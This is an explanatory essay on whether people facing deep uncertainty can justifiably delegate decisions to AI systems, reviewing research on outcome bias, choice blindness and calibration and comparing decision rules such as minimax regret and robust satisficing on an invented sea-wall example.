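# Whether decisions under deep uncertainty can be delegated to AI when people cannot judge their own

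## Deep uncertainty and the argument against delegation

People face deep uncertainty when they have to make a decision but do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Governments face it when they plan for climate change or build infrastructure meant to last a century, and individuals face it when they choose a profession or a spouse. Some of these people also do not trust their own judgement about the decision.

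Someone in that position may prefer to let another party choose. Strictly, delegation means that the other party's choice takes effect without the delegator judging it afresh. Until recently that party was a human expert, a committee or a friend, but it can now also be an AI system. Villiger (2026) observes in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that people already ask language models where to invest their money and whether to leave their partner, and that the answers usually seem reasonable at first glance. People disagree about whether anyone can justifiably go further and delegate such a decision, and the disagreement depends on what kind of uncertainty the delegator faces.

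### Risk, unknown probabilities and deep uncertainty

Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A roulette player is in this position, and a transport ministry that uses decades of stable records to budget for next year's road accidents is very nearly in it. Both can calculate what to expect on average, though not what will actually happen, and anyone can check their calculations.

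In other cases people can list the outcomes but do not know their probabilities. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call this ambiguity. Enough further information would supply the probabilities and turn the problem into one of risk. In Villiger's example, a diner who has never eaten shellfish does not know the chance of an allergic reaction but can look it up (Villiger gives roughly 3%). Similarly, a health agency that does not know how often a new vaccine causes a rare side effect can run a larger trial.

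Under deep uncertainty that remedy fails, at least for as long as the decision can wait. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview from the American policy research institute, has three parts. Experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on:

1. the model, meaning how the driving forces in the system relate to one another;
2. the probabilities of the key variables in that model;
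3. the values, meaning how to weigh the possible outcomes against each other.

RAND joins the parts with "and/or", so any one of them is enough.

A couple deciding whether to have a child may face all three kinds of uncertainty. They have no reliable model of how a child would change their lives, since much depends on which child they get, so they also have no sound probabilities. Valuing the outcomes is even harder. Villiger takes up the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that people learn what parenthood is like only by becoming parents, and that the experience may change what they value.

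*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), an early source of the three-part definition, works through a public case, sustainable development over the twenty-first century. Nobody knows how fast economies will grow or how far growth can be decoupled from environmental damage. The interested parties would also rank the same futures differently, so Lempert and colleagues scored strategies by four measures of success. They recall that confident forecasts have done badly, citing the Club of Rome's "Limits to Growth" study and the failure to foresee the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War.

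RAND's wording covers both stakeholders who cannot agree and people who do not know. Stakeholders who cannot agree may each be sure of their own view, in which case their problem is one of bargaining or voting. The question of delegation is most pressing for people who do not know, because they are unsure of their own view.

### Small worlds and large worlds

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The expected value of an option *f* is the sum, over all states *s* the world might be in, of P(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*)), where P(*s*) is the probability of the state and u(*f*(*s*)) is the value of what the option yields in that state.

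Savage illustrates the set-up with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
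| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose each egg in the finished omelet is worth one point, washing a saucer subtracts half a point, and the egg is rotten with probability *p*. Breaking the egg into the bowl is then worth 6 − 6*p* on average, breaking it into the saucer 5.5 − *p*, and throwing it away 5. The bowl is best if *p* is below 0.1, the saucer if *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, and throwing the egg away if *p* is higher. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage splits each state in two, one for each answer, making four states. The method can therefore handle ignorance of how the world works, as long as the cook can list the possibilities.

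The omelet problem is a small world because the chooser can list all its options, states and goals, which nobody can do in a large world. Savage illustrated the difference with two proverbs. Following "Look before you leap" means foreseeing everything and settling on one complete plan now, while "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" lets the chooser wait. *Making decisions in large worlds* restates the point by saying that a large world has bridges one cannot cross before coming to them. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to take the first proverb to its extreme and plan one's whole life in a single decision, and said nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He therefore proposed artificially confining attention to a world small enough for the recipe. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for picking that small world, and believed that picking it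 might be a matter of judgement and experience.

Benk and Sokol go further and hold that expected utility theory applies only to small worlds. They quote Savage's word "ridiculous" against using it elsewhere. Savage himself is milder, since he then defends using it in worlds that people have deliberately made small. On either reading, someone has to define the small world before anyone can calculate, and no calculation within it can show whether it leaves out something that matters.

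Large worlds and deep uncertainty overlap but are not the same. When nobody can list the possible states, nobody has a settled model or settled probabilities. But RAND's definition of deep uncertainty also covers disagreement about how to value outcomes, which can arise in quite a small world. Two parents who agree on every fact about two schools may still disagree on how to weigh exam results against a child's happiness.

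### What an AI can do in a decision

An AI system can inform a decision, present options or make the decision itself, and the word "assistance" tends to blur these roles. Suppose a coastal city must choose how to protect itself against flooding. A system that informs supplies material such as tide records, studies and estimates of storm damage. A system that presents options, or an options tool, lists, compares or ranks courses of action (a higher sea wall, restored marshland, moving a district inland) and leaves the choice to the city council. Delegation occurs only in the third role, when the system makes the choice and the city acts on it without the council making its own judgment.

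Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a finer division for automation in general, with four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Acquiring and analysing both count as informing. Selecting and carrying out can be done by different parties. If a machine picked the flood plan and human contractors built it, the city would still have delegated the choice.

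Software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend informs the court, while a streaming service that ranks films by how well they should suit a subscriber presents options. The line between presenting options and deciding is less clear. Benk and Sokol say the AI effectively makes the choice when a tool proposes a single course of action that the user can only accept or reject. Offering more options may not remove that worry, since drawing up the list is itself one level of the decision.

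### The argument

Judging a decision means judging how good the choice was given what the chooser could know at the time, not how it turned out. Benk and Sokol illustrate the difference with a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. The hiker consults a decision tool, which recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was correct and the outcome was bad, but neither fact shows whether the hiker decided well.

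The argument against delegation has three premises:

1. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot confidently judge whether their own decisions are good.
2. Handing over a decision is justified only if one can judge the delegate's decisions.
3. Whoever cannot judge their own decisions cannot judge the delegate's.

Therefore, people cannot justifiably delegate decisions under deep uncertainty.

This argument is a reconstruction. It combines claims that several authors make separately and for their own purposes, and none of the authors named here defends all of it. The conclusion follows from the premises, because premises 1 and 3 together imply that people cannot judge the delegate's decisions, and premise 2 then rules out delegation. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that "judge" changes meaning between premises. The premises don't mention machines, so if they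 hold, they count just as much against leaving such a decision to a minister or a doctor.

Premise 1 draws on the loss of the usual checks. A gambler can redo the calculations and watch the results over many rounds, but a government picking a development strategy for the century has no agreed calculations to redo and makes the choice only once. Lempert and colleagues write that people excel at neglecting inconvenient facts and at talking themselves into demonstrably false arguments, though they also credit people with an unmatched ability to spot patterns and form hypotheses. Villiger holds something close to premise 1 for choices such as parenthood, where he thinks people cannot know by themselves, even in principle, which option has the highest expected value.

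*What machines shouldn't do* (2025), an article on human control of AI, comes closest to premise 2. It argues that nobody should delegate evaluations to machines, partly because nobody can say how effective an evaluating machine is. It also argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, that they would be in a position to change people's values, and that present systems cannot supply the considerations that would justify a verdict. The article is about evaluations of every kind, and a choice between outcomes whose value is in dispute seems a clear case.

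Benk and Sokol provide the closest support for premise 3. Much research on AI advice aims at calibrated trust, meaning that people trust a system as much as it deserves. To measure this, researchers need a standard for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and Benk and Sokol point out that most large-world decisions lack one. Premise 3 goes further. A standard for judging the machine's choices could also be applied to a person's own, so a person who lacks one for their own choices also lacks one for the machine's. Benk and Sokol do not conclude that delegation is always unjustified. They want people and AI systems to work out together what the problem is.

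Villiger reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that if the values of the options do not already allow us to determine the rational choice, AI assistance does not change that, because the data an AI would need about what an outcome would be worth to a particular person do not exist. However, he assumes throughout that users can roughly judge how accurate an AI's conclusions are, while premises 1 and 3 together imply that they cannot.

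### The fallback, and premise 1 turned against it

The usual response is a division of labour in which the AI only presents options and people make the final judgement about which to take. Whoever makes that judgement must be able to reject the options presented. RAND similarly describes its methods as helping people work out a compromise together rather than telling them what to do. The best known of these methods is robust decision making, in which computers test strategies against a great many possible futures. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, justifies this restraint on the grounds that, under deep uncertainty, expert advice that relies on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* describes a conversational version, in which an AI adviser points out an ethical consideration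 that the person has missed but applies no pressure.

A weaker principle is also often called human control. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes this principle, which is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Unlike the fallback, it lets people hand over the final judgement, as long as they choose to do so.

Premise 1 raises a problem for the fallback. Choosing from the tool's list is still a decision under deep uncertainty, so by premise 1 people cannot confidently judge whether they have chosen well. If nobody being able to vouch for the AI's choice is a reason not to let it choose, the same reason seems to apply to people. Yet somebody has to choose, because leaving things as they are is also one of the options. Defenders of the fallback therefore need a reason to give people the final decision other than the claim that people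 will judge well.

Cox (2026) makes a related argument about courts. Cox argues that human judges cannot provide the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, because of normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about which standards are the right ones to apply. The common objection that a judge owes the parties an explanation and a machine cannot give one therefore does not count in favour of human judges. Normative uncertainty also weakens the claim that automated judging would produce better decisions. Those who make this claim may picture something like Hercules, the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. But to build such a machine, Cox notes, somebody usually has to fix its objectives in advance, and people who are unsure which standards are right are unsure which objectives to fix.

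## Whether people can judge their own decisions

Premise 1 is that people facing deep uncertainty cannot confidently judge whether their own decisions are good. Testing it requires a standard that people can apply when they decide, and evidence of how well they apply it. Most of that evidence comes from much easier problems than those involving deep uncertainty. If people judge their decisions badly on the easier problems, they are unlikely to do better under deep uncertainty, but good judgment on those problems may not carry over.

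### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The quality of a decision depends only on what the chooser could know at the time, so good decisions can have bad results and vice versa. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man who can have either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so he should take it if he only wants the highest expected payout. One time in five he will get nothing, but that doesn't make the choice worse, because the information he had when he chose would have been the same if he had won. If he needs the $200 for rent, he has good reason to take the certain money, and winning the gamble would not have made it wise to risk the rent.

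Poker players criticize judging a play by how the hand ended, which they call "resulting". The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, explains that a player who always takes the better odds will lose many hands but still come out ahead over a long run.

Outcomes have some value as evidence, but they don't help much with judging one's own choice under deep uncertainty. Baron and Hershey point out that an observer who doesn't know what the decision maker knew may reasonably suspect a bad decision after a disaster. People judging their own decisions already know what they knew when they decided. Someone can also learn what is in an unfamiliar deck by drawing card after card, but that takes a series of similar draws.

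### The process standard

Decision analysts therefore judge how someone reached a decision. Tani and Parnell, in *Use the Appropriate Decision Process*, count six elements of decision quality. In the usual list they are frame, alternatives, information, values, reasoning and commitment. For the coastal city that must protect itself against flooding, they come to roughly this:

- **Frame:** whether the council is working on the right problem, which might be keeping people safe rather than keeping the shoreline where it is.
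- **Alternatives:** whether it has looked for options that differ in kind, such as moving a district inland, and not only for walls of different heights.
- **Information:** whether it has gathered what it can about tides, storms and costs, and knows how reliable that material is.
- **Values:** whether it has settled what it wants and what it would give up to get it.
- **Reasoning:** whether the choice follows from the other elements.
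- **Commitment:** whether the people who must build and pay for the plan will actually do so.

The council can go through this list before the first storm arrives. On this basis, SDG's *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, a consultancy's account of its own framework, claims that people can know at the time whether they have decided well. It says that those who followed the process correctly can say with confidence that they made the best possible choice given their alternatives and information. If that were true under deep uncertainty, premise 1 would be false.

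It holds only in part. When experts disagree about how the sea will behave and residents disagree about what the old harbour is worth, the council can't complete the information and values elements, however diligent it is. It can establish that it left out nothing it knew how to include, which is worthwhile but doesn't show that it made the best choice. The National Academies' guide accounts for this by including adaptivity among the marks of a good decision, alongside competence about facts, competence about values, and practicality. An adaptive decision can be revised when facts or values change.

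The process standard can also conflict with judging by results. Suppose the city's engineer followed every step and the wall failed. The city should keep the engineer if it applies the process standard, but look for another if it judges by outcome. Someone has to choose between the standards, which is a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. Keren and de Bruin (2003), in *On the Assessment of Decision Quality*, note that second-order decisions lead to third-order ones, and so on without end. They also suggest that different classes of decision may each require their own criteria, so that no single standard would fit them all. Benk and Sokol take from the same chapter the point that laying out the structure of a problem is the hard part, and that choosing is nearly trivial after that. If so, a decision's quality depends mostly on how the problem is framed, and a council has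 no procedure for proving that its frame is right.

According to the handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, most accountability systems judge people on both process and outcome, and shift the weights with the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several cues. Holding them accountable for their process rather than their results consistently improved their judgement in relatively simple tasks, but the advantage did not carry over to more complex ones, where the pattern of the cues matters. Decisions under deep uncertainty look more like the complex tasks, which is some reason not to rely on process alone.

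### How results colour the verdict

People often fail to apply the process standard even when they accept it. Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The descriptions included every relevant probability. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The gap averaged 0.70 points over seven such pairs of cases. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. They asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

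Forty students rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and a gamble on a wheel that would pay $300 or nothing, using a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they gave him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 if the wheel would have paid nothing but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300, even though he had good reason to turn down the gamble in both cases.

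Across the five studies, participants also thought a decision maker was more competent after a good outcome and were more willing to let that person decide for them, though choosing a delegate this way means choosing partly for luck.

The original samples were small, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues preregistered their predictions and repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

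Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they also showed the bias (0.64). The small number suggests that most people never held the analysts' standard, rather than holding it and failing to apply it. The replication used a single scenario. No group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the replication cannot show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

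Hindsight bias instead changes how likely people think an outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had students read about a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not learn the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who read that the British had won put it at about 57%. Baron and Hershey recount that Fischhoff also asked people to answer as others who did not know the outcome would, and their estimates were still too high. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in their own cases to exclude this effect. In ordinary life the two biases can combine, so a council whose wall fails will tend to think both that the storm was foreseeable and that the decision was poor.

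Both biases depend on knowing the outcome, however, and the participants in these experiments were rating other people's choices. The experiments therefore don't show that people misjudge a decision they are about to make. But the biases do make it harder for people to learn from past decisions, which could make them better judges. A council that builds a cheap wall and happens to get twenty calm years will conclude that it reasoned well, and may reason the same way next time.

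### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) examined the more basic question of whether people know what they chose and why. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

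Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the photos before asking them to explain their choice. Participants objected immediately to 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and detected no more than 26% even when every later sign of detection was counted. In the other cases, they explained the choice they hadn't made in as much detail and with as much certainty as their real choices. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. If people can't tell the option they chose from the one they rejected, they seem badly placed to judge whether they chose well.

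Two studies from 2025 weaken that inference. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed each of them the wrong picture eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps immediately, and correctly picked out 84% when they later looked at a sheet of all the pairs. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swaps they had not reported. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of it. Swaps were easier to notice than in the original study, because participants looked at the picture for five seconds before speaking and nobody performed a card trick, so the higher figures don't directly refute the original 13%.

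*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, found that whether people report a swap depends partly on how competent the researcher seems. Midway through the first experiment, with 77 students, a fake error message appeared on the screen, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it, either seeming confident or admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the seemingly incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one. The effect faded over later swaps, and an online experiment with 442 people found a smaller difference, again only at the first swap. The paper also notes that Johansson and colleagues expected most people to spot the swaps if told to look for them.

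The remaining evidence suggests that people can fluently justify almost anything in front of them, which is a narrower claim than that they are blind to their own choices. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. A mayor who explains a flood plan smoothly has therefore not shown that those reasons led to it, and the mayor may not know whether they did. But the choices in the study were quick ones about looks, with little at stake. A council that has argued over a plan for a year has minutes and drafts to consult, and would presumably notice if someone swapped the plan.

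### How far confidence tracks accuracy

If people could tell when their judgement is reliable, premise 1 would lose much of its force, even though they often err. Psychologists measure this ability as calibration: a person is well calibrated if, of all the things they call 70% likely, about 70% happen. Weather forecasters come fairly close to this when predicting rain, but senior financial executives do not. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports on more than 13,300 stock market forecasts that such executives in the United States made over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but the return fell within those ranges 36% of the time.

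The best-known evidence about forecasts of public affairs is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He followed 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected tens of thousands of their forecasts over roughly two decades. Many of the questions had three possible answers, such as growth, decline or no change. On average, the experts did worse than they would have by giving each answer the same probability, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends did clearly better than the experts. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything by one big idea were less accurate and more confident than those who drew on many.

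Later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging and showed that people can learn to judge how much they know. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a contest in forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The top 2% or so of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, were accurate and well calibrated, and most stayed so from year to year. About an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved ordinary volunteers' accuracy by roughly a tenth.

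The tournaments gave forecasters unusual help in doing so, because each question had a fixed list of answers and a closing date, usually within a year, and forecasters saw their scores. In the previous section's terms, the organisers had already reduced a large world to a small one. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance for forecasts around five years ahead. They doubt that anyone can forecast more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

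A later paper by Tetlock and colleagues qualifies this a little. It covers forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Some skill is therefore possible over long horizons, but a specialist in 1988 had no obvious way of knowing on which of those topics specialist knowledge would help.

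### When intuition deserves trust

Experienced people often choose without calculating, and sometimes they are right to. Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, set out to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions under which intuition should be trusted.

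The environment must be regular, with stable links between cues a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, because fires in similar buildings behave in similar ways and a wrong guess becomes clear within minutes. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because the odds stay the same, even though any hand may lose.

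Poor feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself, and he became more confident as his predictions came true. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn that strong confidence in an intuition is no guide to whether it is valid, and advise asking about the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

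Neither condition holds under deep uncertainty. If people don't know how the system works, they can't tell which cues are reliably linked to outcomes, and those links may change while they watch. Feedback on a century-long development strategy arrives after the people who chose it have died, mixed with the effects of wars, inventions and other events. A couple who have a child get feedback every day, but they never see what their life would have been like without one, and their values may have changed since they decided.

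Parts of such a decision can still meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks but not at others that feel much the same. The city's engineer may have excellent intuitions about whether a foundation will hold, having seen many hold and some fail, but know no more than anyone else about where people will want to live in 2100.

### Three readings of premise 1

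The claim that people "cannot confidently judge" their own decisions could mean that they cannot be justifiably confident they chose well, cannot rank the options at all, or cannot spot bad reasoning. These claims differ in strength, and the evidence supports them to very different degrees.

There is good evidence that people's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether their judgments are right. Executives and political experts gave probabilities that did not match what happened. The people who did better had clear questions and regular scores, which are rarely possible under deep uncertainty. A council that feels sure it has found the best flood plan for the next eighty years therefore has little reason to feel sure. Such decisions may still be good, but the people who made them can't tell with any assurance.

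The evidence does not show that people cannot rank options at all. Some rankings need no probabilities. If two builders offer the same wall on the same terms and one charges twice as much, the cheaper offer is better in every future the council can think of. More generally, option A beats option B if A does at least as well in every future anyone takes seriously, by every measure of value the parties hold, and better in at least one of those futures. This rule usually gives an incomplete ranking. It eliminates the overpriced wall but does not settle whether a fairly priced wall is better than restored marshland, which is the parties' main disagreement.

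Students failed to spot bad reasoning in one case from Baron and Hershey's experiments, though the case was designed for another purpose. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed not to treat it at once unless the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Of 1,000 such women, 50 have the cancer and 40 of them test positive, as do 190 of the 950 who are healthy, so a positive result raises the chance of cancer only to 40 in 230, or about 17%. Even that result would not justify immediate treatment under their rule, and the X-ray carries cost and danger, so the physician should not order it. On average, the 41 students nevertheless approved of ordering it, with ratings of 11.2 and 16.8 depending on whether the woman turned out to have cancer, and disapproved of not ordering it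 (−9.3 and −1.0).

So people can miss bad reasoning even when they have all the figures. But a few lines of arithmetic can expose the mistake before anyone knows how the patient fares. Other flaws can be found without arithmetic. A resident who cannot say which flood plan is best may still notice that one ignores the river behind the town, which has burst its banks twice in living memory. The resident has to know about the river, but doesn't need a model of the sea or a settled view of what the harbour is worth. People are still better placed to reject some plans than to vouch for the one that is left. Nobody can point out a hazard they have never heard of, so a plan in which nobody finds a fault may still be a poor one.

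Premise 1 therefore supports only the claim about confidence in the argument against delegation. That claim can rule out delegation only if premise 2 means that people may hand over a decision only when they are justifiably confident that the delegate will choose well. If premise 2 requires only that people be able to catch a delegate's bad reasoning, their lack of confidence in their own choices does not show that they fail to meet it.

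## Rules for choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A council that cannot be confident in its flood plan still has to choose one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, most of which need either no probabilities or only rough ones. These rules can lead to different choices even in a problem small enough to fit in a table.

Suppose the coastal city has three options, and the sea may rise a little, moderately or a lot by the end of the century. The invented figures below give each option's total cost in construction and flood damage. The city could raise the low wall later, and the wall's cost after a large rise includes that work.

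| Option | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Low wall | 50 | 80 | 150 |
| No wall | 0 | 120 | 400 |

In the formulas that follow, *c*(*f*, *s*) is the cost of option *f* in future *s*.

### How the rules work

The council could make its best guess at the probabilities and choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum over all futures of P(*s*) × *c*(*f*, *s*). If it guesses 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, having no wall costs 0.7 × 0 + 0.25 × 120 + 0.05 × 400 = 50 on average. The low wall costs 62.5 and the high wall 100, so the council builds nothing. But few experts could claim to tell a 5% chance of a large rise from a 10% chance so far ahead. If the chance is 10%, and that of a small rise is 5 points lower, having no wall costs 70 and the low wall 67.5, so the council builds the low wall instead.

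The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the *f* with the smallest value of max *c*(*f*, *s*). The worst costs are 100 for the high wall, 150 for the low wall and 400 for no wall, so the rule selects the high wall.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on models that combine the climate and the economy, describes choices made this way as often too conservative. The rule can also lead to too little caution. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that a single disaster scenario can settle the choice even if the options hardly differ in it. Suppose the council adds a fourth future in which an ice sheet collapses and floods the city whatever the council builds, at a cost of 1,000 with the high wall, 995 with the low wall and 990 with none.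 Wald's rule now favours having no wall, because that saves the cost of a wall that would be useless in the worst case.

Savage's rule is instead to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of option *f* in future *s* is its cost there minus the lowest cost of any option there, or *r*(*f*, *s*) = *c*(*f*, *s*) − min *c*(*g*, *s*), where *g* ranges over all the options. The lowest costs in the three futures are 0, 80 and 100, so the regrets are 100, 20 and 0 for the high wall, 50, 0 and 50 for the low wall, and 0, 40 and 300 for no wall. The low wall has the smallest maximum, 50, and adding the ice-sheet collapse doesn't change that, since no regret there exceeds 10. However, regret depends on which options are on the list, so adding an option can change the choice among the others.

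Climate economists use this rule when their models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain parameters but keeps rival model structures separate, because experts don't agree on how probable each structure is. It then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across those structures and, as the title indicates, finds that this favours faster emissions cuts.

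A council that satisfices sets a limit *L* on what it will accept and looks for the option that stays within it, *c*(*f*, *s*) ≤ *L*, in the most futures. At a limit of 120, the high wall passes in all three futures, and the low wall and the no-wall option each pass in two. At a limit of 90, the low wall passes in two futures, the no-wall option passes in one, and the high wall passes in none. At a limit of 40, the no-wall option passes in one future and the two walls pass in none.

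Finally, a council that can't name one probability may still be able to name a range. Suppose it keeps the chance of a medium rise at 25% and puts the chance of a large rise, *q*, between 2% and 20%. The expected cost is then 100 for the high wall, 57.5 + 100*q* for the low wall and 30 + 400*q* for no wall. Under the maximality rule, the council rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. It therefore rejects the high wall, because the low wall costs less throughout. Having no wall is cheaper than the low wall if *q* is below about 9.2% and more expensive if *q* is above that, so the council may choose either. Under a more cautious version, maxmin expected utility, the council judges each option by the probability in the range that is least favourable to it. It would then choose the low wall, which has an expected cost of 77.5 when *q* is 20%,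 compared with 100 for the high wall and 110 for no wall.

*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) used bounded probabilities of this kind to compare ways of dealing with an invasive species. The analysis added up scores on separate criteria, a simplification that limits which preferences it can represent.

| Rule | High wall | Low wall | No wall | Favours |
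|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost on a best guess | 100 | 62.5 | 50 | No wall |
| Worst cost | 100 | 150 | 400 | High wall |
| Maximum regret | 100 | 50 | 300 | Low wall |
| Futures within a limit of 120 | 3 | 2 | 2 | High wall |
| Futures within a limit of 90 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Low wall |
| Expected cost, large rise 2–20% likely | 100 | 59.5–77.5 | 38–110 | Low wall or no wall |

### Choosing a rule is a judgement

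Each option in the table comes out best under at least one rule, so the council has to choose which rule to use, and it needs reasons that the table doesn't contain. An insurer that takes thousands of similar gambles can expect its errors to average out, which is a good reason to use expected cost. A city that one disaster would bankrupt has more reason to look at the worst case.

The low wall does tolerably well under most of these rules. Someone who recommended it for that reason would be using another rule, which is to choose the option that does tolerably well under most rules.

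An AI system told to minimise maximum regret would recommend the low wall, and anyone could check its arithmetic. But whoever gave it that rule and the list of futures has already made much of the decision. A council member who wants the high wall can get it by arguing for a limit of 120, without mentioning walls. If the system chooses the rule itself, the council has delegated that judgement too, and checking the arithmetic won't show whether the rule is good.

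### Whether "good enough" is a good standard

Many analysts of deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define it as asking what outcome would be good enough, then seeking the option that produces such an outcome under the widest set of circumstances. They think people who aim to maximise utility under such severe uncertainty may be deceiving themselves.

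In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine two challenges to the norm. One is that it may rely on hidden probabilities, because counting the futures in which a plan is acceptable amounts to treating them all as equally likely. Suppose analysts consider a small, medium and large rise in sea level, and one flood plan is acceptable only if the rise is small and another only if it is large. Each plan passes in one future out of three. If the analysts split the large rise into "large" and "very large", the second plan passes in two futures out of four and wins, although they have learned nothing new about the sea.

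The objection does not apply to the sea-wall table. At a limit of 90, the low wall is acceptable in every future where having no wall is acceptable, and also in the medium rise. Whatever probabilities the futures have, the low wall is at least as likely as no wall to stay within the limit, so the council can rank the two without counting futures. Robust satisficing is well justified in cases like this, but the council needs some way of weighting futures when each plan succeeds where the other fails.

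The other challenge is to explain why anyone should stop at good enough. At a limit of 150, both walls pass in every future, so a strict satisficer has no reason to prefer either, even though the low wall would save 50 if the sea barely rose. An optimiser who cares about robustness would keep comparing them. Mogensen and Thorstad look for a justification in decision theory and voting theory, and use what they find to choose between versions of the norm. We can picture the voting idea by treating each future as a voter who approves of every plan within the limit, as in approval voting. This explains why a plan with broad support might be a sensible choice, but someone still has to decide which futures to include.

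The strongest reply for the city seems to be that if it can't borrow more than 120, that limit is a fact about its finances, and staying below it matters more than saving money elsewhere. But many limits have no such basis, and then the decision depends on whether the limit is set at 90 or 120.

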